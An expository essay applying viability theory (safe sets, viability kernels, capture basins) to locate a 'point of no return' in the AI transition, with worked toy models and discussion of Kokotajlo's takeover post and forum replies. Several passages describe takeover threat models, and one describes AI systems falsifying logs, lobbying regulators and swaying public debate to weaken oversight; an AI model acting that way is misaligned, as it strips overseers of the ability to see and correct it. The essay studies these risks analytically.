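# Choosing the state variables and the safe set in formal models of the AI transition

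## What a point of no return means in a formal model

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from being a tool for particular tasks to doing a large share of a society's work and shaping many of its decisions. A formal model of the transition describes that period in simplified mathematical terms. The modeller picks a few quantities to follow through time, writes rules for how they change, and specifies how people can influence them. One use of such a model is to work out whether there is a moment after which nothing people could do would keep the outcome acceptable and, if so, when it comes.

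A point of no return is the moment after which the bad outcome can no longer be avoided. It usually comes before the outcome, much as a heavy ship can be bound to hit a pier while it is still in open water. Where it falls depends on choices the modeller makes at the outset, including what to count as acceptable. Some people would call the world safe as long as humans can still correct AI systems, some as long as no AI has taken over, and some only as long as human institutions are really in control. Viability theory provides a common language for comparing these views. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed it from the 1970s onwards to study how to keep a changing system within limits, and other researchers have since applied it to fisheries, forests and climate policy.

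### States, controls and the safe set

A state variable is a quantity that the model tracks over time. The values of all the state variables at one moment make up the state, and the set of all possible states is the state space. A control is an action that people can choose at each moment, within stated limits. The safe set is the collection of states that the modeller counts as acceptable and wants the world to stay in. (Viability theory calls it the constraint set.)

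A toy model with invented numbers shows how these fit together. It has two state variables, dependence and speed. Dependence, $d$, is how many tenths of a country's critical work only AI can do, from 0 to 10. Each year dependence rises by the current speed, $s$, which ranges from −1 (people take a tenth of the work back) to 3. The control, $u$, is a change in the speed. People can lower it by one, leave it alone or raise it by one.

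$$d_{t+1} = d_t + s_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t + u_t, \qquad u_t \in \{-1, 0, 1\}$$

Let the safe set be all states with dependence of 6 or less, and let the country start at $d = 0$ with speed 2. If nobody acts, dependence runs 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, and the country leaves the safe set (the breach) in year 4.

Most published models run in continuous time. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, give the general form, following Aubin:

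$$\dot{x} = f(x, u), \qquad x \in X, \quad u \in U$$

Here $x$ is the state, $\dot{x}$ is its rate of change, $X$ is the state space, $U$ is the set of available controls, and $f$ is the function that gives $\dot{x}$ for a state and a control. A policy assigns a control to every moment. A solution is the path through $X$ that results from one starting state and one policy.

Their own example is about climate and the economy rather than AI. The state variables are the carbon in the atmosphere, the world's economic output and its accumulated knowledge of renewable energy. The two controls are slowing growth and promoting renewables. The safe set has a maximum for carbon and a minimum for output, so a world can leave it by heating up or by becoming poor. The controls in such a model are deliberately weak, because people can nudge the climate or the economy but can't set either to a chosen value.

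### The viability kernel

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021), a paper on controllers for machines, points out that failure can already be unavoidable from a state that has not yet failed. Checking at each step that the next state is still in the safe set is therefore not enough to stay safe. In the toy model, a country with dependence 6 and speed 2 is inside the safe set, but its dependence will be 8 next year whatever anyone does.

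The viability kernel is what remains of the safe set after the removal of all such doomed states. For a safe set $K$ and a set of controls $U$:

$$\mathrm{Viab}_U(K) = \{x_0 \in K : \text{some solution with } x(0) = x_0 \text{ has } x(t) \in K \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}$$

A state belongs to the kernel if people have at least one policy, starting from that state, that keeps the world in the safe set forever. Membership means that such a policy is available, not that people will follow it. The toy country, for example, starts inside the kernel but still fails if everyone does nothing. A policy that only delays failure does not count, however long the delay.

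Massiani and colleagues call the kernel the largest safe set. A trajectory can stay inside it as long as people choose well, but once outside, the trajectory fails within finite time.

When the model has a finite number of states and moves in steps, a simple pruning rule computes the kernel. Start with the whole safe set. Delete every state from which no action leads to a state that is still on the list. Then go through the shortened list again, because some of the survivors may have relied on states that have just gone. Stop when a pass deletes nothing. Written out, with $g(x,u)$ for the next state:

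$$K_0 = K, \qquad K_{n+1} = \{x \in K_n : g(x,u) \in K_n \text{ for some } u \in U\}$$

After n passes, the list holds the states from which people can stay safe for n more steps.

The toy model has 35 safe states (seven levels of dependence times five speeds), few enough to work through by hand. The table gives the highest level of dependence still on the list at each speed.

| Speed | At the start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
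|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first pass removes the states that overshoot within a year, such as dependence 5 at speed 2. The second pass removes dependence 4 at speed 2. Braking takes the country from there to dependence 6 at speed 1, which looks acceptable until one notices that the first pass has already struck that state off. The third pass removes one more state and the fourth removes none, which leaves 25. There is a formula behind the table. A country that brakes as hard as it can from a speed $s$ of zero or more still adds $s + (s-1) + \dots + 1$ tenths before it stops, so it is in the kernel exactly when

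$$d + \tfrac{1}{2}s(s+1) \le 6.$$

The second term is a stopping distance. At speed 3 it is as long as the entire safe set, so only a country that starts from zero dependence can stop in time.

Continuous variables give infinitely many states to check, so the rule needs an approximation. Kittel and colleagues use the Saint-Pierre algorithm, which lays a finite grid over the state space and treats the movement around each grid point as a straight line. The grid itself introduces numerical errors. The algorithm also needs a bounded state space, but variables like economic output have no natural upper limit, so they replace each such variable $x$ with $x/(x_{\text{mid}} + x)$. This maps values from zero to infinity into the range from 0 to 1, and the grid resolves values near the chosen scale $x_{\text{mid}}$ best.

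### When some of the moves belong to others

So far people have made every choice in the model. In an AI transition they would not. A rival company may release a system early, another government may refuse a treaty, and AI systems may themselves act against the people trying to control them. A cautious modeller can give these moves to an opponent and change one clause in the pruning rule: keep a state only if people have an action that leads to a surviving state *whatever the opponent does*. With $w$ for the opponent's move and $W$ for the moves open to it:

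$$K_{n+1} = \{x \in K_n : \text{some } u \in U \text{ gives } g(x,u,w) \in K_n \text{ for every } w \in W\}$$

People have to commit to $u$ before they see $w$. The resulting kernel is no larger than before, because the opponent can always do what the original model assumed.

Suppose that in the toy model competition between firms may or may not raise dependence by an extra tenth in any year. To guarantee safety, people must plan for this to happen every year. Slowing to speed 0 is no longer enough, because dependence would still rise; they have to reach speed −1 to hold it steady. The kernel shrinks from 25 states to 18. At speed 2, the highest level of dependence from which the country can be sure of staying safe falls from 3 to 0, and at speed 3 no states remain in the kernel.

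Whether the worst case is the right standard depends on who or what is behind the move. It seems about right for an adversary that looks for weaknesses. Market competition isn't directed at finding weaknesses, so a modeller who assumes the worst possible luck every year will place the point of no return too early, perhaps so early that the result is useless. Assuming that competitors cooperate will place it too late.

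### Leaving the kernel and getting back

The point of no return is the moment at which a trajectory leaves the viability kernel. In the toy model without an opponent, the inactive country moves from dependence 2 in year 1 to dependence 4 in year 2, at speed 2 in both years. Only the first of these states is in the kernel, so year 1 is the last year in which braking works. Dependence stays at an officially acceptable level until the breach in year 4, but from year 2 the breach can no longer be prevented. If people also need protection against the extra push from competition, their last chance to brake is year 0. After that, braking no longer guarantees that they will avoid a breach, whether or not the push comes.

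A kernel is a region of the state space and contains no dates. Kittel and colleagues note that the definitions of viability theory depend on time only qualitatively, so they can speed up or slow down time in their model, by different amounts in different states, without changing the kernel. Getting a date requires following a particular trajectory through the region. Two researchers can therefore agree on which states are past the point of no return and still give dates ten years apart, because they disagree about how fast the world is moving.

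All this answers the question "can we avoid ever failing?" There is another question a modeller might care about more: "if we do fail, can we still get back?" The tool for it is the capture basin. The modeller names a target set $C$, the states that the world should reach or return to, and the capture basin contains every state from which some policy gets there in finite time:

$$\mathrm{Capt}_U(C) = \{x_0 \in X : \text{some solution with } x(0) = x_0 \text{ has } x(T) \in C \text{ for some finite } T \ge 0\}$$

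The path may run through unacceptable states. Kittel and colleagues also define a stricter version, in which the path must stay inside given limits until it reaches the target. They use the term "trenches" for states from which no policy ever leads back to the desirable region.

The viability kernel of the safe set is a better target for most purposes than the safe set itself. Every state in the safe set reaches the safe set at time zero, so with the safe set as the target, the doomed country at dependence 6 and speed 2 would count as able to get back. With the kernel as the target, "getting back" means reaching a state from which people can stay in the safe set.

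Adding one rule to the toy model shows the difference. Once dependence reaches 8, too few people remember how to do the work, so the speed can no longer go below zero. In year 2, the inactive country is already outside the kernel. If it starts braking then, dependence goes 4, 6, 7, 7, 6. The country is outside the safe set in years 4 and 5 and returns in year 6 with its speed at −1. If it waits until year 3 to brake, dependence goes 6, 8, 9 and stays at 9. A modeller who tolerates temporary failure therefore puts the last chance to brake in year 2, one year later than a modeller who does not.

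The choice between the kernel and the basin depends on whether a system can recover from failure. Massiani and colleagues treat failure as absorbing, meaning that a system never leaves the failure set once it enters. This suits a robot that has fallen off a cliff. The kernel and the basin then give the same answer, because a path that fails once can never return to safety. In the climate model of Kittel and colleagues, a world can cross a boundary and come back, so the answers can differ. The definition of the basin also puts no limit on $T$, so a recovery that takes four centuries counts as much as one that takes four years. A modeller who wants to exclude slow recoveries has to add a deadline.

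### Kokotajlo's argument about dates

The idea of a point of no return entered discussions of AI risk without this mathematics. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) is about career planning. People who expect advanced AI soon often conclude that they should avoid plans that take many years to pay off, such as a doctorate, because by then it may be too late. Kokotajlo argues that the relevant date is the day on which "we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk", rather than the day on which AI systems hold political control of the world. That day might come years before the milestones forecasters often use, such as the first four-year doubling of world output or the deployment of an AI more capable than any human.

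Kokotajlo gave three examples of how it could already be too late while humans still appear to be in charge:

- A laboratory has built a superhuman AI agent and keeps it confined. Nobody knows how to align it, that is, how to make it pursue the goals its makers intend. Other groups will soon build and release their own versions, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The only thing that could oppose those systems is another unaligned one. The conquest might take years, but the game is over.
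- Many weaker, narrow AI systems spread through the economy and begin to speed up growth. Their capabilities improve much faster than the techniques for making them safe. So much money is at stake that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down or to keep AI out of positions of power. People wish they had built a movement earlier, when resistance was weaker.
- AI is not very capable yet, except at persuasion. Persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. In a variant, the people who work on AI risk have themselves fallen apart as a community, or have become worse at finding the truth.

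In all three examples, the world has left the kernel but is still inside a safe set defined as "no AI takeover". They differ in how the world left the kernel, which matters when building a model. Even if the laboratory holding the confined agent behaved perfectly, its rivals' releases would still decide the outcome. In the booming economy, the set of available controls has shrunk because slowing down has become politically impossible. The toy model cannot represent that change, because its controls are the same in every state. Kittel and colleagues make the same assumption to keep the notation simple, but note that letting the controls depend on the state is a straightforward extension. The persuasion example needs a state variable that few people would think to include, something like the quality of public reasoning, which determines what people can do about everything else.

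Kokotajlo cited the philosopher Toby Ord for the same idea, that when a catastrophe's effects are delayed, people should focus on the time when they can still act. He added that influence might decline over several years instead of vanishing in a day, and that the decline might already have begun. In a later edit, he distinguished points of no return that AI causes from those that a nuclear war or a pandemic might cause. He wrote that AI forecasts should be about the first kind, while a decision about whether to go to graduate school should take account of both.

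### The ball and the net

In LessWrong's yearly review of older posts, one commenter on Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* agreed that the time to prevent something comes before it happens. But the commenter objected that Kokotajlo wrote about the point of no return as if it were a fact about the world, when it exists only relative to a class of interventions.

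The commenter's example was a ball with a mass of 1 kg, falling under gravity. When does it become impossible to stop the ball from hitting the ground? The question has no answer until someone says what is available to stop it. Suppose that it is a net that can hold anything below a certain strength limit $P$. The comment calls this limit a force, but the force of gravity on the ball is the same throughout the fall. What grows is the ball's momentum, its mass times its velocity, and with momentum the commenter's sum comes out right. A 1 kg ball dropped from rest has a momentum of $9.8\,t$ kg·m/s after $t$ seconds, so the point of no return comes at

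$$t = P/9.8 \text{ seconds}.$$

A ball dropped from 122.5 metres lands after five seconds. With a net that holds up to 19.6 kg·m/s, the point of no return comes after two seconds. A net twice as strong moves it to four seconds, and a net that holds more than 49 kg·m/s can catch the ball at any point before it lands. The fall is identical each time. The commenter added that it would be odd to treat the date of the point of no return as an independent fact and then use it to work out how strong a net to buy.

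Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with everything except the annoyance. He said his post might have given the misleading impression that the point of no return was an objective fact, but that he had not believed this. He also pointed out that the post had defined it relative to a "we", meaning a group of people with some present influence, which could shrink drastically. The commenter was not satisfied and argued that an author who had fully understood the point would have written a post that did not invite the criticism.

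The commenter was right on the substance, and the formal definition already contains the point. The set of controls $U$ appears as a subscript in $\mathrm{Viab}_U(K)$, and computing a kernel requires specifying $U$. For the ball, the state is its height and velocity, the safe set is every height above the ground, and the control is the net. The kernel consists of the states in which the ball is above the ground with a downward momentum that the net can hold, so it depends on the net's strength. The kernel in the toy model also depends on the controls. If people could change the speed by two tenths a year instead of one tenth, the inactive country's last chance would move from year 1 to year 2. If they could not change the speed at all, the country would have been outside the kernel from the beginning, and there would be no point of no return.

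The argument then becomes one about which actions belong in $U$, which can be just as hard to settle. Another participant in the exchange observed that if "could" covers everything physically possible, there is basically never a point of no return, since someone could always happen to type in the source code of a friendly superintelligence. A set of controls that wide makes the kernel useless, because the kernel then excludes almost no safe states. If the set contains only what governments are willing to do this year, the kernel excludes too many.

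Political will is an awkward case. A comment on *AI timelines and points of no return* from October 2025 discusses a "soft" point of no return, where AI systems can still be turned off in theory but not enough geopolitical will is left to do it. The commenter objected that will fluctuates, and asked in what sense there is then no return. In a formal model, the answer depends on how will is represented. If the modeller represents its absence by permanently leaving "turn the systems off" out of the controls $U$, the loss is permanent by assumption. If will is a state variable that can recover, the same world may lie outside the kernel but inside the capture basin. It may even still be inside the kernel if the recovery comes soon enough and people can bring it about.

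Another of the critic's objections still applies when the point of no return is defined formally. The critic argued that real influence is so complicated that there is probably no single identifiable moment when it is lost. Someone pessimistic about alignment should think that much of it has already been lost, some when OpenAI was founded and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not abandon his other work to focus on the problem. Unlike a takeover, which would be a physical event on a particular day, the point of no return has a date that at best approximates a long, continuous decline.

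The kind of kernel described so far does have a sharp edge, with every state either in or out. The usual remedy is to make the model probabilistic and assign each state the highest probability of staying safe that any available policy can achieve from there. In a probabilistic version of the toy model, the extra push from competition comes in any given year with probability one half. A country that brakes from year 0 is certain to stay safe. Braking from year 1 works half the time, and braking from year 2 never works. Someone who insists on a 90 per cent chance of safety therefore has until year 0, while someone who would settle for 40 per cent has until year 1. This concedes most of the critic's point, but the deadline for each level of risk can still be calculated.

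Kokotajlo replied that he meant loss relative to the influence people have now, so earlier losses do not count, and the point of no return comes when most of the little influence that remains is gone. *2020 Review Article*, a January 2022 survey of the forum's posts, summarises him as describing the point at which a takeover becomes inevitable. The survey's definition is close to an exit from the kernel, while Kokotajlo's depends on how much difference people can still make. If a risk has a 95 per cent chance of ending in disaster whatever anyone does, people have lost their influence over it although disaster is not inevitable. People also lose the ability to reduce a risk when the risk has disappeared, so in a model that tracked only influence, solving the problem would also count as a point of no return.

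## Choosing the state variables

A modeller can compute a viability kernel correctly and still get the wrong date if the state space omits a relevant variable. The toy model in the last section needed speed as well as dependence. At dependence 4, a country with speed 1 can brake in time but a country with speed 2 can't, and both would appear at the same point on a chart that plots only dependence.

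### The test for a sufficient state

Those two countries illustrate a general test. If two situations have the same value for every state variable but leave people with different future options, a variable is missing.

Rojas and Wachel (2022), in *On state-space representations of general discrete-time dynamical systems*, trace the idea to the control theorist R. E. Kalman. For Kalman, the state is the smallest set of values at one moment that, combined with all later inputs, is enough to predict what the system will do. Later work turned this into a comparison between histories. Let $h$ be everything that has happened up to now, $u$ a policy from now on, and $y_t(h,u)$ the outcome at time $t$ that the modeller cares about. Two histories are equivalent (the technical term is Nerode equivalent) when no future policy would ever reveal a difference between them:

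$$h_1 \sim h_2 \iff y_t(h_1,u) = y_t(h_2,u) \ \text{ for every policy } u \text{ and every } t \ge 0$$

A list of state variables is sufficient if any two histories that agree on the whole list are equivalent. When chance plays a part, equivalent histories need to give the same probabilities for everything that might follow, but not identical outcomes. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics*, a paper on prediction, groups histories in this way. In a model with controls, the probabilities have to match under every policy.

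For a point of no return, the outcome $y_t$ is whether the world is in the safe set at time $t$, so the right state variables depend on the safe set. For example, a model needs a variable for who really makes a government's decisions if the safe set requires institutional control, but may not need one if the world counts as safe until an AI takeover.

Rojas and Wachel prove that a sufficient state exists for any deterministic system that moves in steps, provided that outcomes don't depend on future inputs and the rules don't change over time. Their construction treats each group of equivalent histories as one state. The result is the smallest possible state, in the sense that every other sufficient description maps onto it. Leaving out a necessary variable can therefore change the answer, whereas including an extra one only adds computing time. The smallest state may still be large, and for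 a whole society it might amount to much of that society's history.

Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) faced this problem with carbon in *The point of no return for climate action*. Some of the carbon emitted in a given year leaves the air quickly, some leaves slowly, and some stays more or less for good. Two worlds with the same concentration today can therefore have different concentrations in fifty years, even if their emissions are identical from now on, so concentration alone is not enough to describe the state. The paper splits the carbon into four parts with different lifetimes and the warming into three parts with different response times, and these seven numbers replace the entire record of past emissions.

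Sometimes the test allows a modeller to drop variables. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) studies a simple model of running, a weight bouncing on a springy leg. A full description of the weight's motion takes four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. Heim and Spröwitz look only at the top of each hop, where the vertical velocity is zero. The distance already travelled doesn't affect what happens next, and total energy is constant, so the height at the top fixes the forward speed and is the only number needed. If the runner could gain or lose energy, height would not be enough, because two runners at the same height could be moving at different speeds.

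State variables are easy to miss when decisions take effect after a delay. Suppose an AI regulation takes a year to have any effect. Two countries have the same dependence and the same speed, but one passed its regulation eleven months ago. Their options differ, so the state has to include decisions that have been made but have not yet taken effect.

To apply the test, a modeller can take two situations with the same value for every variable in the model, imagine people acting identically in both, and ask whether one could stay safe while the other fails. If so, whatever distinguishes the two is a candidate for the list. This usually produces far more candidates than a model can use. A grid with 100 values for each variable has 10,000 points for two variables and ten billion for five. Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016), in *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances*,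 put the practical limit of the standard grid method at about five variables. According to Heim and Spröwitz, faster algorithms for particular classes of systems generally reach six to ten. Any model of the AI transition will fail the strict test, so the modeller needs to consider how much error each omission introduces and in which direction.

### Sorting the quantities

Each quantity in the model must be a state variable, a control, a parameter or a disturbance. A state variable differs from the other three in that its next value depends on its present one. Parameters keep the same value throughout. Disturbances vary from moment to moment, as controls do, but rivals, nature or chance determine them.

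Whether a quantity should be a state variable depends partly on the model's time horizon. A country's electricity supply barely changes in six months, so a short-run model can treat it as a parameter, but over ten years it is a state variable. The choice also depends on whether the quantity carries over from one period to the next. A rival company's decision to release a system this month can be a disturbance, but its stock of chips and trained staff builds up over years. A model in which that stock matters needs a state variable for it, which the rival's decisions raise or lower.

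The choice of state variables also depends on who "people" are. Kokotajlo had in mind people trying to reduce AI risk, who can influence a government's export rules on chips but don't set them, so the rules belong in the state, whereas in a model built for the government they are a control. Two models with identical equations can therefore give different dates because one was built for an advocacy group and the other for a cabinet.

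Treating a quantity that people can adjust as fixed makes the kernel too small and the point of no return too early. In the running model, if the angle at which the leg lands is a fixed parameter, the natural question is which hops settle back into a steady rhythm without steering. Heim and Spröwitz find that this happens only for a narrow range of angles and heights. If the runner can choose the angle at every hop, the relevant set contains every state from which some choice avoids a fall, and it is much larger. The opposite mistake, treating something people can only nudge as a control, is probably more common in discussions of AI policy, where "slow down" often sounds like a single decision.

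### Dependence and braking

A second toy model, in continuous time and again with invented numbers, shows the consequences of that mistake. Dependence, $x$, is now the percentage of a country's critical work that only AI can do. It starts at 20 and grows at a speed $v$ of 10 points a year. Three modellers disagree about how much dependence is acceptable. The strict one sets the limit at 50, the middle one at 70 and the loose one at 90. If nobody acts, dependence passes these limits after 3, 5 and 7 years.

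If policy can set the speed to any value at any moment, speed is a control and dependence is the only state variable. A government can wait until dependence reaches the limit and then set the speed to zero, so the point of no return is the breach itself.

Suppose instead that policy can only cut the speed by $b = 5$ points a year each year. Speed is now a state variable, and the control is the braking. A country that starts to brake at speed 10 needs two years to stop. Its average speed over those two years is 5, so dependence rises by another 10 points:

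$$\text{stopping distance} = \frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 10$$

The government has to start at 40, 60 or 80, which means in year 2, 4 or 6.

The same formula applies to a vehicle that must not pass a certain point. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, write the condition for being able to stop in time as

$$C - s - \frac{v^2}{2u_{\max}} \ge 0,$$

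where $C$ is the point, $s$ the vehicle's position, $v$ its forward speed and $u_{\max}$ its strongest braking. They remark that engineers often simplify such problems by assuming direct control of the velocity, which is much like assuming infinitely strong brakes. The shortcut might do at low speeds. In the dependence model, the point of no return comes $v/2b$ years before the breach. That is a year when dependence grows by 10 points a year, and about ten weeks when it grows by 2. Whether a modeller can get away with treating speed as a control depends on how fast one thinks the AI transition is moving.

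So far the capacity to slow things down has stayed the same, but as a country depends more on AI, it may have fewer people and institutions that can do so. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on losing control of AI that takes its title from a book by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, gives some reasons to expect this. Any overseer needs to sense what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and act. AI systems can interfere with each step, whether on someone's instructions or in pursuit of their own goals. They can falsify logs, lobby regulators or sway public debate. Automating research also leaves fewer human staff in a laboratory to notice or report a problem.

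Let the braking power fall in a straight line from 5 at zero dependence to nothing at 100:

$$b(x) = 5\left(1 - \frac{x}{100}\right)$$

The fixed stopping distance no longer applies, because the brakes weaken while the country is braking. But since $dx/dt = v$ and $dv/dt = -b(x)$, the speed satisfies $v\,dv = -b(x)\,dx$. Adding this up from the start of braking at $x$, where the speed is 10, to a stop at the limit $L$ gives

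$$\int_x^{L} b(z)\,dz = \frac{10^2}{2} = 50, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (100-x)^2 = (100-L)^2 + 2000.$$

For the strict limit, $(100-x)^2 = 2500 + 2000 = 4500$, so $x$ is about 33 and the government has until year 1.3. For the other two limits it has until years 2.6 and 3.4. The stopping distances are 17, 24 and 36 points. A looser limit allows more dependence, but the country then has to finish braking at levels of dependence where the brakes hardly work.

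These calculations assume that any breach is final. If instead people can reverse dependence by braking past zero speed, a temporary overshoot is acceptable, and only $x = 100$ is beyond recovery, the relevant boundary is the edge of the capture basin. The country can return as long as it stops short of 100, so $L$ becomes 100 in the formula and $(100-x)^2$ must be more than 2000. That gives year 3.5, whichever limit the modeller prefers.

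| What policy can do | Limit 50 | Limit 70 | Limit 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the speed at will | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brake with constant power | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Brake with power that shrinks | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| The same, with overshoot allowed | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

*Last year in which action can still succeed.*

In the simplest model (the top row), choosing the loose limit instead of the strict one adds four years. That difference falls to about two years if braking power shrinks, and to zero if overshoot is acceptable. A missing variable can matter more than the choice of limit, but it doesn't always. Under the loose limit, which seems to allow the most time, accounting for shrinking braking power removes 3.6 years, while switching to the middle limit in the simplest model removes only two. Under the strict limit, accounting for it removes 1.7 years, a little less than the gap between the strict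 and middle limits in the simplest model.

The direction of the effect is also an assumption. *Engineering a Safer World* describes how AI could strengthen oversight, for example by helping investigators trace what AI systems have done or by helping societies gather information and deliberate faster. If braking power rose with dependence, as $5(1 + x/100)$, the deadlines would be years 2.3, 4.4 and 6.5, later than with constant brakes. The book also notes that safety standards can take years to develop or change. If a decision to brake has no effect for a year, every deadline in the lower three rows of the table comes a year earlier, and the strict modeller with shrinking brakes has until about April of the first year to decide.

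The overshoot row doesn't show how long recovery takes. If a country starts braking in year 3.5, just before the deadline, its dependence peaks at 95 about thirteen years later and falls back below the strict limit some 26 years after braking began. Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026) study the corresponding problem for the climate and ecosystems in *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*. Earlier work had found that a system can pass a tipping point for a while and come back if the overshoot is small and slow enough. Their paper extends the criterion to a pair of systems in which one affects the other. Whether an overshoot is safe then depends on how strongly the two are connected and how different their speeds are. A long overshoot of dependence might likewise be harmless in itself but damage something the model doesn't track, such as the supply of people trained to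 do the work.

### The same choices in climate models

Aengenheyster and colleagues use a model fitted to the output of large climate simulations to find the latest year in which people can start to cut emissions, at different speeds, and still have a 67 per cent chance of keeping warming in 2100 below 2 °C. If the share of renewable energy rises by two percentage points a year, that year is 2035. If it rises by five points a year, it is 2045. If emissions could drop to zero overnight, which is equivalent to setting the speed at will, it would be in the 2050s. The world can emit the same total amount of carbon from 2015 onwards in each case, 424 billion tonnes, and only the time it takes to stop emitting differs. *On determining the point of no return in climate change* (van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper from the same group, based its method partly on a probabilistic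 version of viability theory.

The limit matters rather more in this model than in the dependence example. Relaxing the target from 1.5 to 2 °C adds about 16 years, and the faster policy adds 10. Accepting a one-third risk of missing the target instead of a one-tenth risk adds seven to nine. These figures allow for temporary overshoot, because the target applies only to the temperature in 2100. According to the paper, ruling out overshoot would make the dates earlier.

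An influential economic model shows what happens when inertia is missing altogether. DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus developed to weigh the costs of climate change against the costs of preventing it, was the main US-based model behind the American government's estimates of the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. Grubb, Wieners and Yang (2021), in *Modeling myths*, point out that in DICE and most similar models the cost of cutting emissions in a given year depends only on how deep the cut is that year:

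$$\text{cost}(t) = c_A(t)\,\mu(t)^{\theta}$$

Here $\mu$ is the fraction of emissions that policy prevents, $c_A$ is a scaling factor that falls over time, and $\theta$ sets how steeply the cost rises. The cost does not depend on what happened in earlier years, so a world that has built only coal plants for thirty years can switch to clean energy as cheaply as one that has been preparing all along. This fails the sufficiency test, because two worlds with the same values in the model would have very different options in reality. The formula also makes waiting attractive, since the cost of a cut falls over time by assumption.

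Grubb and colleagues review evidence that large energy transitions typically take at least 20 to 40 years. A simple repair adds a second cost that depends on how fast $\mu$ changes, which makes the existing level of $\mu$ part of the state. When Grubb and colleagues extended DICE with stylised forms of inertia and learning from experience, the results suggested that the best level of early spending could be several times higher. This result concerns optimal spending, not a point of no return, but the mechanism is the same as in the dependence model. They also mention exceptions, such as coal's share of British electricity, which fell from 35 per cent in 2013 to under 5 per cent five years later, so braking power measured in ordinary times may underestimate what a determined government can do.

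### Bounding the error

A modeller often suspects that a variable is missing but has no equation for it. The modeller can then proceed in two simple ways, which err in opposite directions.

One option is to freeze the variable at a favourable value. In the dependence model, a modeller might measure the country's braking power at the start, when $x = 20$ and $b = 4$, and assume that it stays there. Because braking power weakens over time, this assumption makes the kernel too large and the point of no return too late. Modellers who don't think about a variable at all freeze it at today's value by default, which is a reason to expect the dates from simple models to be too late wherever conditions are getting worse.

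The other is to assume that an opponent controls the variable and can set it to the worst value in its range at every moment. Chen, Herbert and Tomlin proposed this to save computing time. They split a large system into smaller ones and, in each, treat the variables from the others as hostile disturbances. They prove that any state identified by combining the smaller systems' results can reach the target, but the method misses some states that can also reach it. For a safe set, the same reasoning gives a kernel that is too small and a point of no return that is too early.

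The truth lies in between:

$$\text{worst-case kernel} \subseteq \text{true kernel} \subseteq \text{kernel with a favourable frozen value}$$

The next table shows both methods applied to the country whose braking power shrinks. In the worst case, braking power is as weak everywhere as it is at the limit.

| Braking power | Limit 50 | Limit 70 | Limit 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at its starting value | 1.8 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
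| Modelled correctly | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Worst value below the limit | 1.0 | 1.7 | too late from the start |

For the strict limit, the two estimates are only nine months apart, so the modeller could reasonably stop there. For the loose limit, one estimate is nearly six years and the other is zero. With a gap that wide, the variable should have its own equation, or at least narrower bounds. Chen, Herbert and Tomlin narrow their bounds by splitting a variable's range into sections. The modeller can do something similar here by taking the worst braking power separately within each ten-point band of dependence. The deadline for the loose limit then becomes year 3.0, close to the correct 3.4.

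Running the model at many fixed values of the missing variable can miss failures that occur only when the variable is changing. Researchers call this rate-induced tipping. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) describes a system that is always pulled towards a resting point, which shifts as some outside quantity changes. If the resting point shifts too fast, the system fails to follow it, even though the system would have settled safely at every fixed value of that quantity.

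Suppose, for example, that regulators close half of the gap between their knowledge and the abilities of AI systems each year, while those abilities advance by $d$ points a year:

$$\text{gap}_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{gap}_t + d$$

Oversight breaks down if AI abilities get more than 10 points ahead of regulators. Regulators eventually catch up with any fixed level of ability, so a modeller who tests one level after another will find no problem. If abilities advance by 4 points a year, the gap levels off at 8. If they advance by 6 points a year, the gap is 6 in the first year, 9 in the second and 10.5 in the third, when oversight breaks down.

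### The hard and the soft point of no return

These problems are most awkward for political will. The October 2025 objection that political will fluctuates was a response to an essay that distinguishes two points of no return. The hard one comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. The soft one comes when people could still turn them off but won't want to, for instance because the systems have become too entangled with the economy, the military, geopolitics or romantic lives. The essay predicts that the soft one will come first and describes it as about as irreversible as the hard one.

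The kernel depends on which policies are available, not on which ones people will choose, so only the hard version is clearly a point of no return. If the controls include switching off a dangerous system, a world in which everyone could do so but nobody wants to is still inside the kernel. The soft version counts only if people's willingness to act is a state variable that limits the controls, and the model then needs a rule for how that willingness changes.

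In reply to the objection, the essayist said the worry was that everything might become so captive that hardly any independent will to govern is left, which would be a deeper problem than a moment when nobody happens to want regulation.

The sufficiency test shows that the objector and the author are talking about different variables. Take two countries in which political will to restrain AI is zero. In one, voters and legislators are not interested at the moment, but the press is free, elections are competitive and officials have their own sources of advice. In the other, parties, newspapers and ministries all depend on the AI companies for money and information. Suppose a serious accident happens in both. People in the first country may well change their minds within a year, while hardly anyone in the second is in a position to. Will was zero in both countries but their options differed,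 so will alone is not a sufficient state. The model also needs something like the independence of institutions, which determines whether will can recover. The objector is right that low will is not a point of no return. The author may be right that there is one, if will can't recover once independence falls below some level, but neither of them offered evidence on whether such a level exists.

Even when the will to brake can recover, it has to do so in time. In the dependence model with shrinking brakes and overshoot allowed, if braking is impossible until will returns, the deadline for its return is year 3.5. If will returns in year 3, the country recovers. If it returns in year 5, dependence is already 70, and even full braking only delays the final state from year 8 to about year 8.6. The objector similarly remarked that mass unemployment caused by AI could lead voters in a democracy to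 elect a party that wants to stop it, but that on short AI timelines the four years until the next election are far too long. In a slower transition, four years might be soon enough.

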